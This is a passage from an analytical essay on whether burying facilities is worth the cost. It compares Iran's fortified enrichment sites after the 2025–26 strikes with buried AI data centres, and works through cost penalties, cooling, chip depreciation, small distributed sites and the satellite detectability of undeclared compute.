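Later assessments mostly lean towards heavy damage. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) gives the Institute for Science and International Security's total for Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, based on IAEA reports. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* found significant damage but said that some infrastructure remained and that the fate of the highly enriched uranium was unknown. Without access, the IAEA was not much more certain in September 2025 than in June, and its report said in nearly the same words that Fordow was "expected to have suffered very significant damage".

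Fordow's centrifuges have very probably stopped and may mostly be scrap. The halls could be in much better condition, which matters because the tunnel takes longer to replace than any other part of the plant.

### Fordow since the strike

To delay any return to Fordow, Israel bombed the access routes on the night after the American attack. In late July 2025 Iranian crews built roads to the bomb holes and put up a crane near one of the shafts, probably to assess the damage. By November they had filled the holes and left, but the tunnel entrances were still full of soil, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. To use the plant again, Iran would have to repair or replace the ventilation system as well as the machines.

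A second war began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reports that it also included strikes on nuclear facilities but does not name them, so it is unclear whether Fordow was hit again. Al Jazeera describes satellite images from late June 2026 that show Fordow's entrances still blocked and mounds of earth on the roads leading to them. There was no obvious repair work at the main Natanz plant either. Iran could hardly run an enrichment plant at Fordow with the entrances blocked, but the blockage does not prove that the halls are ruined.

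The IAEA knows less about Iran's enrichment sites than it did before the bombing. It halted its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June 2025. That September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran declared it void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a new resolution on Iran. This chronology comes from a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

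Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, the same month the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. But according to the November report, Iran has still given no access to the bombed sites, so the agency cannot conclude that no nuclear material has been diverted. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes Iran as blaming the American president's threats of another attack on its nuclear facilities.

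The attack damaged Fordow, but it also left the attackers with less information about the plant. Before June 2025, inspectors could count the centrifuges there and measure what they produced. Seventeen months later, outsiders were inferring the plant's condition from heaps of earth.

### The deeper halls beside Natanz

Iran had begun work on a deeper site, Pickaxe Mountain (Kolang Gaz La), well before it lost Fordow. The site was meant to replace an above-ground centrifuge assembly workshop at Natanz that an explosion, reportedly caused by Israeli sabotage, destroyed in July 2020. Albright, Burkhard and Hannah judged in *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (2022) that the halls would be deeper than Fordow's. The Media Line's *Israeli Intelligence Says Iran Hid Centrifuges at Mountain Site* gives a depth of about 90 to 137 metres.

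The site may be meant for more than assembly. A Western intelligence official told Albright and his co-authors in 2022 that there was strong reason to believe Iran was building an enrichment plant there, but they could not confirm this. Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes*, thought Iran could secretly install a few thousand advanced centrifuges in the halls, about as many machines as Fordow held and all of a more powerful type.

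A smaller tunnel complex from 2007 lies under a neighbouring peak, and Iran has never explained its purpose. After the June 2025 war, Iran hurried to reinforce the complex's entrances with thick concrete and bury them in soil. Albright and colleagues suspect that Iran may have moved uranium or equipment into it before the American strikes, partly because a satellite photographed a truck leaving the area on 18 June. One truck is weak evidence, and the reinforcement is stronger, though it could also be ordinary caution after a war.

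Neither Israel nor the United States is known to have bombed Pickaxe Mountain in either war. The new halls were unfinished in 2025, which may fully explain why they were not attacked that year. In July 2026, Ben-Yishai's *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) listed other obstacles: an attack would require proof of nuclear activity inside, a fresh American stock of heavy bombs and planning accurate to within metres. Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that CSIS analysts expect the GBU-57 bomb to have difficulty destroying the granite site completely.

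*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) traced a surge of construction that year, but this does not show that the site is in use. The CSIS work found no sign of uranium enrichment there and could not confirm the Israeli claim about centrifuges. Albright and colleagues had pointed out in September 2025 that filling the halls would itself be risky. Iran could gather its surviving uranium and machines there, but it would have to dig them out and move them under constant observation. Otherwise it would have to build up new equipment slowly, while checking foreign parts for sabotage.

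### The plant somewhere at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel's attack began that morning. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

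Diplomats and the Institute for Science and International Security believe it is in a tunnel network near Isfahan's main nuclear complex. Grossi said in March 2026 that the same tunnels probably held a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. On 22 June 2025 the Americans hit the tunnel entrances with cruise missiles, but the damage inside is unknown. An analyst in The EurAsian Times complained that no one seemed to have tried to destroy the tunnels themselves or the material in them.

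Iran had reopened the northern entrance by November 2025 and put two thick barriers in front of it, arranged to stop a missile from flying straight in. Ynet's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying strategic sites amid US tensions* (2026) reports that Iran had buried the entrances again by February 2026. They were still blocked in late June.

The tunnels at Isfahan have probably protected uranium better than Fordow protected centrifuges. Sealed containers of uranium need no steady power and can survive a shock that would wreck a spinning rotor. Iran has also kept some details of the Isfahan plant secret, even after declaring it. An attacker can close the known entrances without learning whether there are any centrifuges behind them.

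### Whether the rock was worth its price

The capacity penalty gives a simple test of whether hardening is worth the money. Suppose an ordinary plant has a constant chance h of being destroyed each year, so it runs for 1/h years on average. A buried plant that costs 1.47 times as much for the same capacity does more work per dollar over its life only if its own annual risk is below h/1.47. The rock therefore has to cut the risk by more than 32%, which is also the middle estimate of the penalty. For example, an annual risk of 10% would have to fall below 6.8%. This assumes that only an attack can end a plant's life and that a year of work is worth the same whenever it comes.

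Fordow's history can't show whether the rock passed this test. The table compares it with the other underground sites.

| Site | Cover over the halls | Public since | Known strikes up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz main plant | about 8 metres | 2002 | Israeli penetrators on 13 June 2025, then two American heavy bombs |
| Fordow | 80 to 90 metres (usual estimate) | 2009 | Twelve American heavy bombs on 22 June 2025 |
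| Isfahan tunnels | no reliable figure | 2005 | American cruise missiles on the entrances, 22 June 2025 |
| New halls beside Natanz | about 90 to 137 metres | 2020 | None |

Natanz went more than 22 years between exposure and its first known air attack, so knowing about a thinly covered plant did not quickly lead an enemy to bomb it. Judged by the dates alone, the rock delayed an attack on Fordow by nine days. Those days could have mattered. Albright's 2024 estimate of 145 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in a month assumed ten working IR-6 cascades. At the same output per cascade, the seven running in May 2025 would yield about 30 kilograms in nine days, slightly more than one bomb's worth, though there is no public evidence that Iran tried to produce it.

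The dates may also understate what the rock did, because Fordow could have protected Natanz. From 2012 onwards, an Israeli raid that destroyed Natanz would have left Iran with a working enrichment plant in the mountain and a strong motive to use it for a bomb, which made a raid less attractive. If this held Israel back, Fordow's rock also helped protect the 50,000 centrifuge places at Natanz, and a comparison of the two plants will not show this.

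The rock certainly made Fordow harder to attack. Israel needed American help, so the decision to destroy the plant also depended on Washington. The Americans used six times as many heavy bombs at Fordow as at Natanz, although Fordow had less than a sixth as many centrifuges. That is one bomb for about 230 installed centrifuges at Fordow and one for about 9,200 at Natanz, where Albright and Faragasso count just over 18,400 in the underground plant. This comparison overstates the difference the rock made, since Israel had already attacked Natanz and the Americans may have used more bombs on Fordow than they needed. But the bombs were scarce enough that a year later Ben-Yishai counted the need to restock them as an obstacle.

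Fordow's bargaining value is harder to measure. The six powers cared enough about stopping enrichment there to single it out in the 2015 agreement, so Iran had something to trade. Iran also gave up very little that it couldn't take back. It kept the underground site and resumed enrichment there in 2019, about four years into a fifteen-year ban. But Iran would have had Natanz to bargain with anyway, and nobody has shown how much extra sanctions relief Fordow brought.

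However, fortifying Fordow so visibly may have invited the strike. A small, deep plant that enriches uranium to 60% looks more like preparation for making bombs than for making fuel. An attacker who expects such a site to become harder to destroy every year also has a reason to act early. Fordow may also have widened the war, because only the Americans could reach it. If it had not been built under a mountain, Israel might have bombed Iran's enrichment plants without American help.

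The pattern of targets gives this argument only limited support. In June 2025 Israel began with Natanz and also destroyed unprotected workshops at Karaj and surface buildings at Isfahan. Sites with little or no cover were therefore not spared. The deepest halls escaped both wars, but they were unfinished in 2025 and apparently not enriching in 2026, so their depth may have had little to do with it.

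Nobody can settle what the rock protected, because there is no comparable case in which Iran built the same centrifuges in an unprotected building. Sabotage, sanctions, negotiations and American reluctance all affected whether and when Israel attacked, and the records that might separate their effects are secret. If inspectors eventually enter the tunnels, they may learn how many centrifuges survived the bombs, but not whether Israel would have bombed Natanz in 2012 if Fordow had never existed.

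## Pricing a buried AI data centre

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, an industry body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed it picked the Bahrain site because Amazon ran American military work there. Amazon declined to comment.

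The drones damaged the buildings and cut the power, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Amazon had divided its Emirati region into three zones with separate power and cooling so that it could survive the loss of one, but the attack knocked out two. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reports that drones struck Bahrain again in April and that Amazon admitted in September that it could not restore some of the data. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

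Russia and Ukraine then began hitting each other's sites. In October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's main internet company, and another that the bank Sberbank was building. Yandex's sites held three supercomputers with American-designed Nvidia chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. Russia's digital ministry responded by recommending that new data centres go underground or into bunkers if their loss would disrupt the government for an hour or more, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). The Emirates are also reconsidering a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that officials may spread it across the country and put some of it underground.

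Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had discussed such attacks a year earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect any state close to a decisive lead in AI to face sabotage by its rivals, most likely through hacking but with missiles if necessary. They think this threat could keep the peace as long as data centres stay vulnerable, so they favour agreements not to fortify them. They also doubt that burial would work. In their view, construction would take three to five times as long, costs would rise sharply, and the site would be difficult to cool, very hard to expand and still open to hackers and disloyal staff.

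They are probably right about the delay and the cooling, but the excavation itself looks affordable. At 2025 and 2026 prices, burying an AI data centre would reduce its capacity per dollar by about 10%, compared with about a third at Fordow.

### What a megawatt costs

Engineers usually measure a data centre by its IT power, the power its computing equipment draws, excluding cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that a data centre typically costs $44 million per megawatt of server power. Chips, servers and other computing hardware account for $30 million of that, and everything else for $14 million.

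The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, has priced a one-gigawatt site that uses a newer generation of chips, Nvidia's Vera Rubin. His example, reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, has 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. The racks come to $32 billion, or 69% of the site's total cost, almost the same share as in Epoch's estimate.

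The two gigawatt figures probably measure different things, though. Foxconn's example works out at 281 kilowatts per rack, while *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, an unsigned compilation of industry figures, gives 180 to 220 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack. Foxconn's gigawatt therefore seems to include cooling and other loads. Per megawatt of IT power, the new racks would cost about $45 million, 50% more than Epoch's figure for hardware.

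Evidence for the cost of the shell is weaker. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, another unsigned compilation, puts the building and land at 17 to 21% of the cost of a facility without its computers. Electrical systems take 40 to 45% and cooling about 20%. Applying those shares to Epoch's $14 million, with some rounding, gives this breakdown:

| Part of the site | Cost per megawatt of IT power | Share of the total |
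|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $30 million | 68% |
| Power supply | $6 million | 14% |
| Cooling | $3 million | 7% |
| Shell, including land | $2.5 million | 6% |
| Fitting out and other costs | $2.5 million | 6% |

Research by the brokerage Bernstein supports the figure for power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article about that research, reports that generators and turbines take about 6% of total spending, transformers 5% and battery back-up 4%, a total of 15%. Bernstein's share for cooling is lower, at about 4%.

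The penalty formula from Fordow also applies here, with s as the cost of the shell and m as the cost of everything else. For an ordinary site, m is $41.5 million and s is $2.5 million per megawatt. If burial triples the cost of the shell to $7.5 million, the total rises from $44 million to $49 million and the penalty is 10%. If the shell costs ten times as much, the total rises to $66.5 million and the penalty is 34%.

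The price of the computers changes these results considerably. The next table varies that price and keeps the other costs fixed. The first row uses an illustrative price for cheaper, ordinary servers, and the last uses Foxconn's price for Vera Rubin racks.

| Computing hardware per megawatt | Penalty if the shell costs 3 times as much | Penalty if it costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 17% | 48% |
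| $30 million | 10% | 34% |
| $45 million | 8% | 28% |

If burial multiplies the price of an AI site's shell by ten, the site does no better than Fordow, where the middle estimate of the penalty was 32%. The shell is about 5 or 6% of the total cost of an ordinary site for both enrichment and AI, so the same multiple has much the same effect. An AI site does better than Fordow only if burial multiplies the price of its shell by less than ten.

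Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a buried project to cost several hundred billion dollars, but we can infer little about the cost of burial from that total because they are discussing the world's largest supercomputer. At Epoch's price, a five-gigawatt data centre would cost $220 billion above ground.

### How much dearer the shell would be

Fordow's main hall covers 3,250 square metres, so it would hold 1,000 racks at 3.25 square metres each, including aisle space. *GPU Cost per kW_IT* gives a power draw of 120 to 140 kilowatts for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the generation before Vera Rubin. At 130 kilowatts each, the racks would draw 130 megawatts.

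Those racks would cost about $3.9 billion by Epoch's figure. A full set of IR-1 centrifuges for the same plant would have cost about $60 million at $20,000 each, so the racks would be worth some 65 times as much. The full price of an ordinary 130-megawatt site is about $5.7 billion, and even the high estimate for the whole Fordow tunnel, $135 million, would add only about 2% to that.

That is too optimistic, because a data centre needs far more space than its racks take up. Transformers, switchgear, batteries, pumps and maintenance staff all need room. Yandex's site at Kaluga, which Ukrainian drones damaged in October, covers 130,000 square metres for 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. That is about 2,060 square metres per megawatt, compared with 25 in the imaginary hall. Kaluga is an extreme comparison, because its racks average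 only 17 kilowatts and the reported area may cover the whole site, including yards.

Kaluga's floor area per megawatt is a useful upper limit on the space a buried AI site would need. If a site needed that much, with an average height of 8 metres and Fordow's middle price of $400 per cubic metre, the shell would cost $6.6 million per megawatt. That is less than three times the ordinary price, and the penalty would be 9%. At $1,000 per cubic metre, which may be more realistic where labour is expensive, the shell would cost $16.5 million per megawatt and the penalty would be 24%.

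A separate Russian estimate is similar. Denis Patrikeev of iKS-Consulting, quoted by Inc. Russia (2026), expects a buried site to cost 30 to 40% more than a surface site of the same capacity and reliability. Surface sites in Russia average 1.2 to 1.3 billion roubles per megawatt of IT power. The state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom is planning underground data centres and is in talks with the mining company Nornickel about building one, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026).

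At the exchange rate of late October 2026, about 80.5 roubles to the dollar, that is $15 to $16 million per megawatt. This almost certainly excludes the computers, because it is so close to Epoch's $14 million for everything else. The extra cost of burial is then $4.5 to $6.5 million per megawatt, and adding it to an AI site at $44 million per megawatt gives a penalty of 9 to 13%. If the Russian figure did include computers, the penalty would be 23 to 29%.

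Patrikeev's estimate is a forecast, not a price anyone has paid, but it covers more than digging. CNews (2026) lists the other items as rock support, waterproofing, mine ventilation, gas monitoring, fire and evacuation systems, hoists, and power and fibre-optic lines down from the surface. Given this estimate and the calculation from Kaluga, the most reasonable assumption is that a buried shell costs about three times as much as one on the surface, and the best single figure for the penalty is around 10%.

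### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

Protecting a data centre on the surface is cheaper than burying it in rock. Patrikeev estimates that protective structures cost 5 to 10% of a surface data centre's price. For an AI site, that is about $0.7 to $1.6 million per megawatt, a penalty of 2 to 4%. A Russian investor quoted in TechRadar's Swedish-language article *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* considered 5 to 10% trivial compared with losing 87% of a site's value and months of operation.

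An Uptime Institute analyst, Peter Judge, has described what such protection might involve. Operators can build screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units, and hang nets or covers to hinder aerial reconnaissance, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). This would do nothing against a heavy penetrating bomb. But the attackers of 2026 mostly used drones, and a mountain is an expensive defence against those. (Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, as TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports, but that is the attacker's own account.)

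Copying data abroad can work better than either. A Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, on 23 September 2026, but only about one customer in twenty suffered because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The owner of an AI system can also keep copies of a trained model in several places for very little money. But a second site of spare chips, kept idle in case the first burns down, costs as much as the first, which makes the capacity penalty 50%.

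Burying a data centre under rock is therefore most useful to an owner who cannot buy replacement chips and who fears attack by weapons heavier than drones. Russia cannot buy replacement chips, and neither could any state under strict export controls.

### Getting power in and heat out

Fordow is a poor guide to how much electricity a buried data centre would need, because centrifuges use little. Even at 1 kilowatt per centrifuge, a high estimate that includes ventilation and chillers, Fordow would draw only 3 megawatts. The same hall full of GB200 racks would draw more than forty times as much, not counting cooling.

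Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the mountain. A cubic metre of water absorbs about 4.19 megajoules for each degree it warms, so

flow (cubic metres a second) = heat (megawatts) / (4.19 × temperature rise in °C)

Removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. The 130-megawatt hall would need 3.1 cubic metres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under fourteen minutes.

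A tunnel cannot carry enough air to cool the hall. Air absorbs so little heat that the hall would need nearly 11,000 cubic metres a second for the same 10°C rise. Even at a brisk 10 metres a second, that flow requires openings of more than 1,000 square metres, about ten times the hall's cross-section. Nvidia's newer Rubin systems depend entirely on liquid cooling anyway, according to the bank MUFG (2026).

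The operator can then discharge the warm water into a river, lake or sea through an outfall and draw in cool water through an intake. Without a body of water nearby, the operator can run the warm water through cooling towers and let some of it evaporate. Evaporating about 54 litres a second would carry off all the heat from 130 megawatts, but the towers have to stand in the open air and need nearly 5,000 tonnes of water a day.

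A data centre sealed inside a mountain could run for only a short time. A water reservoir as large as all of Fordow's tunnels, 76,000 cubic metres on the middle estimate, would absorb the heat from the racks for about 27 hours if the water warmed by 40°C. Diesel generators inside the mountain could replace the grid, but at a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour they would burn about 780 cubic metres of fuel a day, and they would also need air and an exhaust.

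An attacker could stop the data centre without reaching the hall by hitting its power lines, transformers or cooling plant. Mint's *Decoded* notes that damage to power or cooling equipment can also disable intact servers at surface sites. Fordow had this weakness too, but the 130-megawatt data centre's exposed equipment is much bigger, and harder to replace with a few generators.

However, losing power does less harm here than it did to the centrifuges at Natanz. A chip that loses power normally just stops, and operators of long training runs save their progress regularly, so they can resume from the last save. The rock would still protect billions of dollars' worth of chips during an outage. That helps a state that expects to restore power in weeks but could not replace the chips for years. For a state in a race, though, weeks without power could matter nearly as much as losing the building.

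Building a complete second set of the exposed power and cooling systems, at a distance from the first, would help, but it would add about $9 million per megawatt by the breakdown above. Together with a shell that costs three times as much, it brings the total to $58 million and raises the penalty from 10% to 24%. Protecting the supply of power and cooling would therefore cost more than protecting the chips.

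### Mines, bunkers and fjords

Reuters notes that companies have already put data centres in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe. Two of the best known are in Norway. Green Mountain uses a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger, and Lefdal occupies an old mine in the west of the country. Both cool their computers with cold fjord water.

These sites show that a well-placed underground data centre can be kept cool. We can learn much less from them about the price of a new one, because their owners started with existing underground space. The owners could also choose places with cold water and good power connections, whereas a government that wants protection may have to build wherever it has mountains. The United Arab Emirates is a hot desert country with mountains in the north and north-east, and officials there are considering building in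 the mountains only for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.

Russian proposals also favour existing holes. Nornickel appeals to Rostelecom because it has mines, its own power stations, gas fields and spare generating capacity. The governor of Kemerovo, a coal region, has suggested putting data centres in worked-out open pits about 300 metres deep, with buildings of 10 to 16 storeys and cooling water from underground rivers. A pit would make the buildings harder to hit from the side but leave them exposed from above.

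Nobody quoted in the Russian reports expects buried data centres to become common. Artem Semenikhin, an independent expert, thinks they might meet 1 to 3% of Russian demand by 2031, with five to ten sites of 5 to 10 megawatts each. At most, that is 100 megawatts for the whole country, less than the imaginary hall at Fordow would draw. Evgeny Virtser, who runs an engineering company, says there is a shortage of suitable locations, which need stable rock as well as power and communications.

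Cooling is a much stronger objection for the largest AI projects. Removing one gigawatt of heat takes 24 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. The 5-gigawatt Emirati campus would need about 120, the flow of a fair-sized river. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is a much harder problem than smaller underground sites have had to solve, and these figures support their claim. A builder could divide the load among many tunnels, but each would need its own connection to water and power.

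### Chips that age while crews dig

Iran could buy centrifuges before its tunnel was ready and lose little by storing them, but chips lose value quickly. In Foxconn's example, the hardware depreciates by $7.8 billion a year, six times the annual power bill of $1.3 billion. That is 24% of the $32 billion of racks each year, so their book value would reach zero after a little over four years.

Surface sites can go up fast. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was aiming to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months. If burial makes construction take three to five times as long, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, a one-year project would take three to five years. They don't show how they reached those multiples. The digging at Parchin and Fordow suggests that two extra years is plausible for a tunnel complex of modest size.

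Racks bought at the start of a two-year delay would lose nearly half their value before they were used. At Epoch's figure of $30 million per megawatt, the loss is about $14 million per megawatt, almost three times the $5 million extra for the shell. With a four-year delay, the racks would be almost worthless when the hall opened.

The obvious remedy is to buy the chips last, which also gets the owner a newer model. If only the money spent on the shell sits idle for two years, at a capital cost of 10% a year, the shell's cost rises from $7.5 million to about $9.1 million per megawatt and the penalty rises from 10% to 13%. If the money spent on everything except the computers sits idle that long, including the power and cooling equipment, the penalty is 17%.

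Newer racks may not suit the tunnel, though. At Fordow, better centrifuges let Iran get several times as much enrichment from the same space. A data centre hall with power and cooling for 1,000 GB200 racks could run only about 650 Vera Rubin racks at 200 kilowatts each, leaving a third of the floor empty. The newer chips should still do more computing per megawatt, but using the whole floor would require a bigger power supply and more water. The builders would have to guess what future racks would need before anyone had designed them.

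For a government or company trying to stay at the front, lost time matters more than idle money. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months. If that continued for two years, the record would grow about elevenfold, and a site planned to match the old record would open with about 9% of the new one. The trend may well slow as power runs short, but even at half the pace, the site would open with less than a third of the record capacity.

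Depreciation also makes it harder to recover the cost of burial. The test applied to Fordow assumed that only an attack could end a plant's life, so a penalty of 10% would require a cut in risk of just over 10%. The cut must be much larger when chips last only 4.15 years. With a 10% annual risk of destruction, a surface site would run for about 3.4 years on average before an attack or the end of the chips' life stopped it. A buried site that costs 11% more has to run for an average of 3.8 years to do as much work per dollar, which means reducing the annual risk to about 4.5%. The required reduction is smaller if the tunnel later houses a second and third generation of chips, since the owner pays for burial only once.

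The owner could avoid the delay by running the chips in an ordinary building during excavation, then moving the racks underground. This would mean paying for two facilities and one set of computers, or about $63 million per megawatt. The cost penalty would be 30% if the first building stood empty after the move, but most of that money would not be wasted if the owner filled the building with new chips. However, the racks would be above ground during their most valuable years, where a drone could reach them.

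## Estimating what small size and secrecy cost an AI site

Small size alone would reduce an AI site's capacity per dollar only slightly, probably by around 10% at 10 megawatts and 1% at 100. The bigger loss is in total capacity, because the largest known AI data centres of 2026 draw close to a gigawatt, about a hundred times as much as a 10-megawatt site. Several small sites could work together on one training run, but over slow links that might triple the cost. Secrecy adds the risk that outsiders will find the site and shut it down. An inspector can roughly estimate most of these losses, but how much they matter is harder to judge because even a small site can now do a lot.

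### What 10 and 100 megawatts can train

Researchers often count computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, assume that 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts. The usual measure of training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of these a second at its peak. If it averages 40% of that for a year, a site's yearly output is roughly

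FLOP per year = 1.3 × 10^25 × (megawatts of IT power)

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train (quoted in Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Companies rarely publish such figures for their newest models, so the last column of the table assumes that a frontier run, meaning a training run for one of the most advanced models, uses an entire one-gigawatt site for three months.

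| Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | GPT-5-sized runs in a year | Share of a frontier run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | about 2 | 4% |
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | about 19 | 40% |
| 1,000 MW | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^28 | about 190 | 400% |

A 10-megawatt site would need 25 years to complete the frontier run, far longer than its chips would last, and a 100-megawatt site would need 2.5 years. But the 10-megawatt site could repeat GPT-5's training in about six months. Newer chips do more work per megawatt, so a site built today would exceed the FLOP figures, but the shares in the last column stay the same as long as every site uses the same chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a higher power draw, about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, which would cut the yearly outputs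 by about a quarter.

Whether a 10-megawatt site is worrying depends on where governments set the limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A 10-megawatt site would pass the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years.

### Costs that repeat at every site

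Like Fordow, a small AI site has fixed costs, such as a grid connection, a fibre line and guards. If these come to F per site, and a site holds S megawatts at a cost of c per megawatt for everything else, then

cost per megawatt = c + F / S

If c is the $44 million per megawatt of an ordinary AI site and F is, for illustration, $50 million, the fixed costs add $5 million per megawatt at a 10-megawatt site, $0.5 million at 100 megawatts and almost nothing at a gigawatt. The penalty relative to the gigawatt site is 10% at 10 megawatts and 1% at 100. Doubling F to $100 million raises these penalties to 18% and 2%.

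Spare equipment also costs more at small sites. An operator with ten chillers can keep an eleventh in reserve for 10% extra, while an operator with one chiller has to buy a second. Duplicating all the power and cooling equipment at a small site would cost another $9 million per megawatt, a 17% penalty before any other fixed costs.

Burying small sites would duplicate even more construction, because each tunnel would need its own access routes and service rooms. These make up about two thirds of Fordow's tunnel on the middle estimate.

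These losses are modest compared with the cost of the chips. They suggest that a 100-megawatt site gets most of the savings of scale, at least in construction.

### Training across slow links

Training is harder to divide between sites than construction, because the chips working on a model have to keep exchanging updates. Links inside a data centre can carry more than 400 gigabits a second, but links between sites usually carry less than 10, according to *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), so chips spend time waiting for updates.

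Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. This reduces the waiting, but the copies learn from different data and diverge, so averaging them wastes some of the work. A test that measures only how busy the chips are can therefore miss a large loss in what the model learns per unit of computing.

The best recent measurement mainly covers the time chips spend waiting. Rahman reports that the chips training Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model published in 2026, spent 94.5% of their time computing. That improves on the roughly 20% overhead in a 2023 experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026). Neither figure covers the whole loss, and both models are far smaller than frontier ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found that models trained by scattered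 volunteers did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though it was unclear whether the training method was the cause.

The only estimate of the whole loss comes from a model. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fitted a simulator to published experiments and extended it to larger runs. In his simulations, training over links about as fast as a home internet connection costs about three times as much as training in a single cluster. The share of computing lost to splitting ranges from about a fifth in small runs to more than four fifths in some large ones, mainly because the large runs have more copies of the model to average.

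Threefold is probably too high for 10-megawatt sites, because Rahman simulated much smaller groups of chips to test a very strict proposed limit on unregistered hardware. Better links also help. Sevilla and Troynikov (2025), whose work Rahman summarises, thought it feasible to join 23 large data centres into a 10-gigawatt network with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. But those sites would average more than 400 megawatts each, so the result is weak evidence about 10-megawatt sites.

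The loss from splitting could easily outweigh the cost of burial. A 10-megawatt site with a buried shell and $50 million of fixed costs would cost about $54 million per megawatt, a penalty of 18% over a large surface site. If splitting also wastes 10% of the computing, the penalty is 27%. If it triples the cost, the penalty is 73%, more than twice the middle estimate for Fordow.

An owner who only wants to run a finished model avoids most of this penalty, because a single cluster can answer a user's request alone and only a little text has to travel in or out. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference for arms control. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but limit their link to the outside to a speed that is enough for text answers and too slow for efficient training. The penalty for running models at small sites is therefore close to the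 fixed costs alone, and an estimate based on training would be much too high.

### Signs of an undeclared site

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can identify in satellite images: large pale-roofed halls, substations, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling fans. Repeated images also show how fast a site is being built. The images cannot show chips, and a hall without its surrounding equipment can look like a warehouse. The study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings with no clear signature.

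Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit lower, at about 10 megawatts. They rely on a classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. The main clue is cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre may fit into 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 megawatt, a data centre's chillers look much like those of a hospital or supermarket.

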